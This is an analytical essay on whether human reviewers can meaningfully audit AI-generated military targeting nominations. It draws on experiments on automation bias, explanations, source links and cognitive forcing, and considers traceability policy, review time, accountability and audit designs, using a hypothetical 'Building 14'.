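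Under the House wording, the 30 days would not begin until the investigation is complete. Officials described the report as all but complete, but the Pentagon insists that the investigation is ongoing. Even then, sending the report to a committee would not make it public. Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control of the defence committees on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). They could then press for the report even if the final bill omits the requirement.

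## Do reviewers check the evidence they are shown?

At Minab, commanders reportedly had warnings about old intelligence and approved the strikes anyway, so showing people evidence doesn't guarantee that they will act on it. Researchers have run many experiments in which people get a recommendation from software, with or without reasons or sources, and then make their own decision. Most participants were students or paid online workers, and no lives depended on their answers. But experiments let researchers plant wrong recommendations and count how many people catch them, which would be very hard with real strikes.

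Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot missile's automated identification of aircraft contributed to three deaths, partly because crews defaulted to the automated settings. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the opposite happened in 1988, when the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian but the crew rejected the identification and shot it down.

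A useful record would make a reviewer more likely to accept good nominations and less likely to accept bad ones. A record that raises trust in both only makes the reviewer agree more often.

### Reasons that persuade even when they are wrong

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal and colleagues asked online workers to decide whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, with about 100 people in each group. They set the software's accuracy at 84%, close to that of people working alone, so that each could correct the other's mistakes.

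People judging beer reviews on their own got 82% right. When they saw the software's answer and its confidence, they got 89%. When the software also highlighted the words that had most influenced its answer, they got 88%, which was not significantly different. Explanations brought no significant improvement on book reviews or law school admission questions either. On the beer reviews and law questions, explanations made people more accurate when the software was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

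They also tried something closer to an evidence ledger. When the software had low confidence in its answer, it showed the case for its second choice as well as its first. People then agreed with it less often, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve, perhaps because doubting an answer is easier than finding a better one. This may matter less in targeting, because a reviewer who doubts that Building 14 is a weapons store can send the nomination back without working out what the building is.

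### When checking is easier than doing the work

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 online workers, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. Software suggested an answer, which was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only this answer, and others also saw the software's proposed route drawn on the maze. When the answer was wrong, the route went through a wall.

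The first study, with 340 people, compared how often the two groups accepted wrong answers:

| Maze | Reduction with the route drawn (model estimate) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, 10 × 10 | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Medium, 25 × 25 | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Hard, 50 × 50 | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |

The estimates are on the scale of the study's statistical model, and only the last is clearly above zero. People could find the exit of an easy maze themselves about as quickly as they could check the route, but on a hard maze, following a line to see whether it hit a wall saved a lot of work. In another study, written directions such as "left, up, right" did not reduce reliance on wrong answers, since following them on the maze also took effort. In a further study, 114 people accepted fewer wrong answers when correct ones paid more.

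*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation allowed this and whether the person and the software together did better than either alone. They did better together in all five results with verifiable explanations, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people did just as well when they saw only the software's answer and confidence. The pattern is strong, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves, after the results were known.

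Most of the explanations that failed listed or highlighted the inputs that mattered most to the model, as a feature attribution for Building 14 would. Fok and Weld consider such an explanation's faithfulness to the model largely irrelevant to the decision. A perfectly faithful breakdown could show a reviewer that the detection contributed 40 points without letting them check whether the building contains weapons. It could still help an engineer find a fault in the model.

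By this standard, hardly anything in a targeting file can verify the main claim, because neither a photograph of crates nor an informant's report proves what is inside. But a reviewer can verify smaller points, such as whether four sources really agree or when someone last checked the building's use. Finding an error there removes part of the case for attacking, even though it doesn't prove that Building 14 is a clinic.

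### Committing to an answer first

Another approach is to change when people see the recommendation. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing", or screen designs that make people think before accepting an answer. They analysed results from 199 online workers who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. The software identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

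Some people saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others had to choose an answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to get the advice. When the advice was wrong, the results for finding the right ingredient were:

- **No software:** 49%
- **Advice and explanation at once:** 8%
- **Forcing:** 27%

When wrong advice appeared immediately, people accepted it 64% of the time, compared with 48% in the forcing groups. The standardised effect sizes were 0.66 for finding the right ingredient and 0.36 for accepting the wrong one. Forcing reduced the harm from wrong advice, but people still did much better on these questions without the software.

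Across all the questions, forcing barely changed accuracy. People got 57% of ingredients right with it and 56% with immediate advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that forcing also made people less likely to accept correct advice. A command might accept that drawback to prevent more mistaken attacks.

Average accuracy can hide differences in how often reviewers approve mistaken attacks. Suppose two reviewers each assess 50 real weapons stores and 50 other buildings. One wrongly approves 10 attacks and wrongly rejects 10, while the other wrongly approves 18 and wrongly rejects 2. Both are right 80% of the time, but the second approves almost twice as many mistaken attacks. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that the balance between these errors can depend on the software's design. People who received recommendations were about as accurate overall as people whose software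 was built around hypotheses, but they required less evidence before accepting an answer.

The effort of rejecting a suggestion can also lead people to accept it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. Targeting software would create the same problem if approval took one click and rejection required a written explanation.

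### Links that few people open

A source link seems to meet Fok and Weld's test if someone opens it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 American adults answered factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly. They varied whether the chatbot was correct, whether it explained its answer, and whether it gave three links to real and relevant websites.

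| The chatbot's answer came with | People's accuracy when it was right | People's accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with the chatbot more often, whether it was right or wrong. Links alone helped in both cases and are the clearest example here of a record that improves judgment, although 68% of people still accepted the wrong answer. Adding an explanation to the links seems to have removed most of their benefit when the chatbot was wrong. This could be partly chance, but it is a reason to worry about fluent summaries placed above the sources.

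People opened at least one link in about 28% of tasks without an explanation and 22–25% of tasks with one. Without an explanation, they opened links about as often when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. If the whole 10-point gain came from people who opened a link, the links corrected roughly a third of those people. Links also raised the average time people spent on a wrong answer from 53 seconds to 83.

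People's confidence also rose, from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale, when a wrong answer came with links, even though most people had not opened any. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) gave people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. They also found that citations increased trust, even when the citations were random. Trust was lower among people who checked them, though people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to check. A row of four source numbers beside "weapons store" could therefore reassure a reviewer who never clicks on them.

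Other studies have recorded even less checking. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots and tracked their mouse movements. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but students held the cursor over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5. The sample is tiny, and a student can read a reference without moving the cursor to it. However, the students were asked to judge accuracy, as reviewers are.

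When asked, people report checking much more often. In the survey in *GhostCite* (2026), 77.3% of those who answered said they always verify a reference from an AI tool, even if it looks perfect. The respondents differ from the students and may be more careful, and confirming that a paper exists takes less work than reading it. Still, a command that wants to know whether reviewers open source reports should record how often they do so instead of asking them.

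Where the link leads also matters. *Traceable Text* (2024) tested links from each phrase of an AI-written summary to the matching passage in the original. With the links, readers answered questions faster and more accurately, especially when the summary contained invented material. The test used one kind of text and a narrow set of questions. For Building 14, clicking "four sources agree" could open the four passages side by side, each with a code for its original source. The reviewer might then notice that "source 4471" appears twice without having to open the full reports.

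### Cadets and the general public

In a survey experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, 9,000 adults in nine countries had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was wrong in half of the advice conditions.

People with a moderate amount of AI experience changed their answers on an AI's advice most often, an estimated 25% of the time, compared with 20% for those with the least experience and 16% for those with the most. Since the advice could be right or wrong, a higher rate isn't necessarily worse. People also changed their answers more often when they had done badly during practice, and slightly more often when the adviser was said to have undergone "extensive testing and training".

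Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a fair substitute for military staff because there was no reason to expect a difference on this task. Kahn and colleagues then gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and found a difference between them and 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the easier trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those percentages are based on all the easier trials, including those in which the advice was right. When the researchers modelled only the trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

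This is encouraging, but the cadets' rate is based on only 20 mistakes. The cadets had also done better in practice (77% correct, compared with 52%) and took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar. The model adjusted for practice scores and experience with AI, but the comparison can't establish that military training caused the difference.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures probably overstate aversion. The study counts advice as followed only if someone switched to it, so people whose first answer was already right seem to count as rejecting it. If they were not counted this way, the figures would mean that both groups rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations.

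Cadets were more sensitive than the public to how well tested the adviser was said to be. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. The public hardly distinguished between the two. This suggests that officers might use an on-screen line about a classifier's test history. The line would need to be accurate, because cadets responded to the description even though it had no connection with whether the advice was right.

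Neither aircraft study gave people reasons or sources to check. The trials of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses included intelligence analysts, but tested how they weigh evidence, not how they review a finished recommendation.

### From online workers to targeting officers

Trained officers know more than online workers and have stronger reasons to be careful. The cadets' results and the effect of higher pay in the maze studies suggest that officers would accept fewer wrong recommendations. Bansal and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to experts making high-stakes decisions.

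Other differences make an officer's job harder. The experiments planted mistakes in between 16% and about half of the recommendations. If targeting software is right more often, reviewers may become less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The beer reviewers also learned after every answer whether they had been right, while a targeting officer may never find out.

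Checking also takes time: an extra 30 seconds on each of 1,000 targets adds up to more than eight hours. Thirty seconds was the average extra time for simple quiz questions, when most people opened nothing. Reading an intelligence report would take longer, if the reviewer had permission to open it. A website can also confirm the answer to a quiz question, but the informant's report would only repeat the claim that Building 14 holds weapons.

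The percentages from these experiments therefore shouldn't be used to predict how many bad nominations officers would catch. The finding that people check more when checking is quick and useful seems more likely to apply to them, because it appeared in quite different tasks and officers are also short of time.

### Which records help people find errors

A score breakdown has the weakest support as an aid for reviewers. It most closely resembles the explanations that made people agree more without making them more accurate overall. At Building 14, it might help a reviewer choose which item to open first, but the reviewer would still have to open the item to check it.

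There is better evidence for source links, particularly links to the exact passage. Each link should show the date and original source, since most people won't click it.

The evidence for conflict warnings is promising but indirect. In the chatbot experiment, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that put the share at about half (213 million of 430 million). People were more accurate when an explanation contradicted itself, but the researchers had not added the contradictions on purpose, so something else about those questions may have helped. A warning that two reports have the same informant would be just as quick to check, but a general warning about old intelligence would give the reviewer nothing so specific.

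Making people judge first had a large effect in the meal experiment when the advice was wrong, but this requires evidence they can judge for themselves. Reviewers could look at the image of Building 14 and write down what they think it shows before seeing the classifier's label. Someone who wrote "crates, contents unclear" might then hesitate to accept the label "weapons store". Reviewers couldn't do the same with the informant's report, because it already contains the claim. This step might also take too long to use on every target, so a command could reserve it for buildings near homes or records with a conflict warning.

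All four methods work on evidence already on the screen. The aircraft studies could not test whether people notice a problem that the software does not show, such as the missing clinic note.

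## Can these records support an audit before approval?

An audit before approval can stop a bad strike only if five premises hold:

1. The record contains the evidence that matters.
2. The reviewer can open it in time.
3. Any breakdown of the software's score is faithful.
4. A reviewer who looks at the evidence will find the errors in it.
5. Finding an error stops the strike.

If each of the five premises holds 90% of the time when the earlier ones do, the audit would stop 59% of bad nominations. At 80%, it would stop 33%. These rates are invented to illustrate how an audit could miss many mistakes even if the records work fairly well at every step.

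### The traceability principle

The Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, including that its AI should be "traceable". Under the wording it reaffirmed in 2021, "relevant personnel" should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, including "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". A 2019 draft in the Defense Innovation Board's *DIB AI Principles supporting document* applied this standard only to "technical experts". The final version is broader and could include the officer who reviews Building 14.

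But the principle covers AI systems, not individual nominations. A reviewer might know how developers trained the classifier but not know that two of the four items came from one informant. The word "appropriate" also lets the department decide how much a reviewer needs to understand.

It is unclear how much weight the traceability principle still carries. The AI strategy that the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, issued in January 2026 does not mention it (Department of War, 2026). The strategy says that "speed wins" and orders officials to bring all existing AI policy into line with it. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) reports that the document does not mention ethical use of AI, but also does not explicitly rescind the department's long-stated preference for meaningful human control. One of the strategy's orders might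 help reviewers by making it easier to connect a system like the one that holds the clinic note. It requires every part of the department to keep a catalogue of its data, and any office that refuses a data request from the Pentagon's chief AI office to justify the refusal within seven days.

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance*, a paper by developers, describes traceability in more practical terms, as explanations, forced clicks and logs. In one imagined scenario, an officer guarding a military camp must click on each of the software's reports to confirm that they have seen it. The software logs the reports and the clicks so that others can review the situation afterwards. These logs would be useful to an investigator, but people often click on a message just to dismiss it, so a click doesn't prove that the officer read the report.

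### Evidence outside the record

A good record would show that two of the reports on Building 14 came from the same informant and that nobody has checked the building's use in nine years. Either fact is a reason to send the nomination back, and whoever rechecked the building might then find the clinic.

However, the most important fact was outside the nomination file in both Belgrade and Minab, as it is for Building 14. The file can also be full of wrong evidence. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Hehir (2026) warns that an algorithm's error can pass undetected from one system to the next until people base decisions on false data. A reviewer would then see several records that agree because they all repeat the same error.

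For this reason, the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, from April 2025, recommends that users cross-check a system's output against all other reasonably available intelligence. This is sensible, but it gives the reviewer more to read, and someone has to decide what counts as reasonably available. The clinic note, for example, was available to anyone who knew which system to search.

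The premise is therefore too strong. In a weaker, more realistic version, the record doesn't have to contain the clinic note if it shows that nobody has looked for evidence of civilian use.

### Eighty-six seconds or an hour and a half

One person approving 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have 86 seconds for each. Ten people working round the clock would have about 14 minutes for each target, or three and a half minutes for each of Building 14's four items. Staffing those ten desks would take about 30 people in eight-hour shifts. If two people had to check every nomination independently, the time per target would halve.

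Staff can check planned targets before the campaign starts, so these figures do not measure how long each review took. Ten reviewers working eight hours a day for 20 days would have 96 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, which is enough time to open every source and telephone an analyst. But the earlier they check, the more time there is for a building's use to change before the strike, so someone would also have to recheck any record that had changed.

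Reviewers can also divide their time unevenly. On the day of the strikes, the ten round-the-clock reviewers have 14,400 minutes between them. If they spent five minutes on each of 900 routine nominations, they would have 99 minutes for each of the other 100. This works only if the software or the staff can tell which 100 need more time, and the line "four sources agree" would make Building 14 look routine.

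The main disagreement about these systems is over whether review can keep up. CSIS is optimistic about Maven in its explainer. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, in addition to a tenfold gain from computer vision. Some of the time saved could go to reviewers. But if a command uses that time to produce more nominations, each reviewer will have to check more of them in the same amount of time.

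The ICRC's objection is about how that pressure affects people. Its submission calls a person who launches an attack based solely on a system's output "a human rubber stamp". The ICRC repeated the concern to the UN Security Council in *We cannot let AI be deployed on the battlefield without oversight*, where it blamed the systems' speed and scale and said automation bias made the problem worse. Its *Frequently asked questions* (2026) still lists over-reliance on outputs among the main risks. The ICRC does not oppose the software itself, and it accepts that careful use could give commanders a fuller picture and help them avoid harming civilians.

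Witnesses made a similar case to a congressional human rights commission in September 2026. According to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn cited her country's war as an example of AI compressing decisions from hours to minutes. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* agrees that the current form of oversight cannot work when targeting happens at machine speed, but concludes that allies should redesign it by agreeing in advance which judgments must remain human and using the same technology to improve oversight.

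The time available for review partly supports both sides. A command that plans a campaign for weeks can give reviewers enough time, so rubber-stamping is not inevitable. The critics are probably right about targets that appear during the fighting or that staff add to the list in the last few days.

### Finding the mistake

A faithful breakdown can reveal that software reached its answer for a bad reason. In another of the developers' imagined scenarios, a classifier fails to identify a boat as civilian or military, and a heatmap shows that it misinterpreted a harpoon on a fishing boat. The tests of feature attribution found that real heatmaps and score breakdowns have a much less consistent record.

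A reviewer can catch many errors without assuming that the breakdown is faithful. To see that two reports came from "source 4471", the reviewer needs an accurate link to the source, but doesn't need to know how the software weighted the reports. The same is true of the old facility record. The breakdown must be faithful only when the reviewer relies on it, for example to decide which items are safe to skip.

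Many people in the user experiments did not open the right evidence even when it was on the screen, or accepted wrong answers anyway. They did better when a check was quick and could settle the question.

The ICRC recommends training users to recognise automation bias and giving them a record of the limits of a system's testing, including whether anyone has tested it outside simulations. A note that a classifier "has never been tested on clinics" would be useful to Building 14's reviewer. Keeping these notes current could be difficult, since the Pentagon's 2026 strategy calls for the newest commercial AI models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. Officers would have little time to learn a model's typical mistakes before it was replaced. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the September hearing that small changes in a statistical system's input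 can substantially change its output. Experience with an older model may therefore be a poor guide to where a new one fails.

### From a doubt to a decision

Reviewers can formally return a nomination, and a specific error gives them a good reason to do so. This should be the easiest premise to satisfy, but past cases are discouraging. The officer who doubted the Belgrade target telephoned twice, but the bombing went ahead, and commanders reportedly bypassed the age warnings before Minab.

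In both cases, the doubts apparently came from someone other than the person with authority. A commander may still be free to proceed after an analyst objects, because under US doctrine the agencies' votes don't limit the authority to attack.

An error may also weaken the case without defeating it. In the invented ledger for Building 14, counting the informant only once lowered the probability of a weapons store from 97% to 89%. Commanders might disagree about whether 89% is high enough to proceed, and someone who has spent two days preparing a strike will find it easy to decide that it is. A command could reduce this temptation by deciding beforehand which defects stop a nomination. For example, it might refuse to approve a building if the only evidence of its use is a single informant and a record more than five years old.

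### The prospect of an investigation

Someone could accept all these objections and still argue that detailed records improve decisions, even if nobody reads them before the strike, because approvers are more careful when they know an investigator may read them later.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the many psychological studies of this idea and found that being answerable to others can reduce bias, have no effect or make it worse. For accountability to encourage self-critical thought, people have to know before they form an opinion that they will answer to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about how they reached the decision, not just how it turned out, which researchers call process accountability.

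In an interview published by Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. He added that people must respect the audience and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

An investigation after a strike meets few of these conditions. It usually begins because civilians have died, so an approver who accepts weak evidence will probably never have to explain the decision if the strike happens to hit a real weapons store. The approver also has a more immediate audience, the commander, and if the commander wants a long list by morning, everyone knows it.

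Experiments on whether accountability helps people use automated aids have had mixed results. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 undergraduates had help from software that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable software made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those whom the researchers held accountable. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that imposing accountability on pilots did not significantly change their performance in flight scenarios with automation failures. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors, but this is only a correlation, and careful pilots may simply feel more accountable.

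Applied to targeting, the research supports checking a random sample of approvals, including those that turned out well. Reviewers would then know in advance that an inspector might ask how they reached any decision, which would give them a much stronger reason to take care than a log kept for use after a disaster.

### Who the record protects

A detailed record can also make it easier to blame the reviewer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the crash of Air France Flight 447.

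For Building 14, the log might accurately show that the reviewer dismissed a warning about the nine-year-old record and approved the strike 80 seconds later. But it might not show who gave the reviewer only 80 seconds, who wrote the summary, or who decided not to connect the system with the clinic note. An investigator would be able to trace the reviewer's mistake to a named person and a specific time, but could only describe everyone else's mistakes as a vague "process failure".

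This could discourage reviewers from checking at all, because a reviewer who opens the old record and still approves the strike has visibly ignored a problem, while one who never opens it can claim not to have known. The rules would have to treat an unopened source as the reviewer's choice if there was time to read it, and as the command's responsibility if there was not.

Elish's argument is compatible with holding reviewers responsible. The ICRC insists that people, not machines, must determine whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for it, and a commander who knowingly overrides a specific warning has made a real choice. A fair record would therefore include the working conditions: how many nominations were waiting, how long the reviewer had, which sources they lacked permission to open, and who had set the deadline. It should also preserve objections, such as an officer's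 note that "two of these reports are the same person", written before a superior approved the strike.

### Flags, holds and samples

The ICRC's recommendations provide a starting point for designing the review itself. It wants screens that show how old the underlying data are and how much weight they receive, and that let users challenge the output. It also suggests purposely slowing down at certain points to leave time for deliberation. Several designs could put this into practice:

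| Design | What it would do for Building 14 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory flag | Warn that the facility record is nine years old | The reviewer can dismiss it |
| Hold | Block approval until someone rechecks the building's use | It delays good nominations too |
| Contrary evidence first | Put the old date and the missing search for civilian use above "weapons store" | It can't display a note that nobody has linked |
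| Shared-source warning | Show that both human reports come from source 4471 | It needs both agencies to use the same code |
| Full audit of a sample | Search other systems and perhaps find the clinic note | It probably won't select Building 14 |

Nobody appears to have published a trial of these designs with targeting officers, so any ranking is partly a guess. A shared-source warning seems to offer the most benefit for the effort, because it takes seconds to read and identifies a specific mistake. Showing contrary evidence first also takes little effort. But if every nomination opened with the same three cautions, reviewers would soon learn to scroll past them.

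A hold is stronger than a flag only if it is hard to release. The Minab platform reportedly required only a senior officer's approval for flagged sites. The hold on Building 14 should stay in place until someone other than the approver records new evidence of the building's use.

Holds also have to be selective. If a recheck takes 30 minutes, 200 holds among 1,000 nominations would take 100 hours of work, which ten people could finish in ten hours. With 800 holds, the work would take 400 hours, but ten people working around the clock could do only 240 hours in a day. Commanders would then be under pressure to release holds in bulk. They would also need a way to override a hold in an emergency, because leaving a real weapons store intact can also get people killed.

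A full audit of a sample is the only design in the table in which auditors are likely to search outside the file. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 nominations contain a serious error and auditors examine 50 at random. They have about a 64% chance of selecting at least one of the 20, and a 5% chance of selecting any particular one, such as Building 14. On average they will select one, so even if they catch every error in the files they examine, an average of 19 bad nominations will remain. If they notice only half the errors in those files, their chance of finding any falls to about 40%.

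A clean result is therefore only mildly reassuring. About 36% of the time, the sample would include none of the 20 errors, so even perfect auditors would find nothing. They would have to examine nearly 140 nominations for a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

Auditing a sample tests the process better than it protects any given target. It can protect more targets if the audit takes place before the strikes and the command acts on the findings. If staff find one duplicated informant, they could search the 950 unsampled nominations for the same problem, which might take software a few minutes. If the mistake was a missing note, they could hold every nomination near the same town until someone had searched the system that contained the note. At four hours each, 50 full audits would take 200 hours, which is feasible during weeks of planning but probably not on the first day of a war.

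An audit's credibility also depends on who conducts it. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders often doubt the independence of internal audits, partly because organisations rarely share the results. A team from another command could see secret files and would have less reason to protect the people who wrote them. It would need staff and data, and the Pentagon has been losing both in its civilian-harm work. According to Military Times, the Pentagon's inspector general found in May 2026 that personnel had left or moved to other jobs, funding for a civilian-harm data platform had ended, and the senior committee overseeing the effort had stopped meeting.
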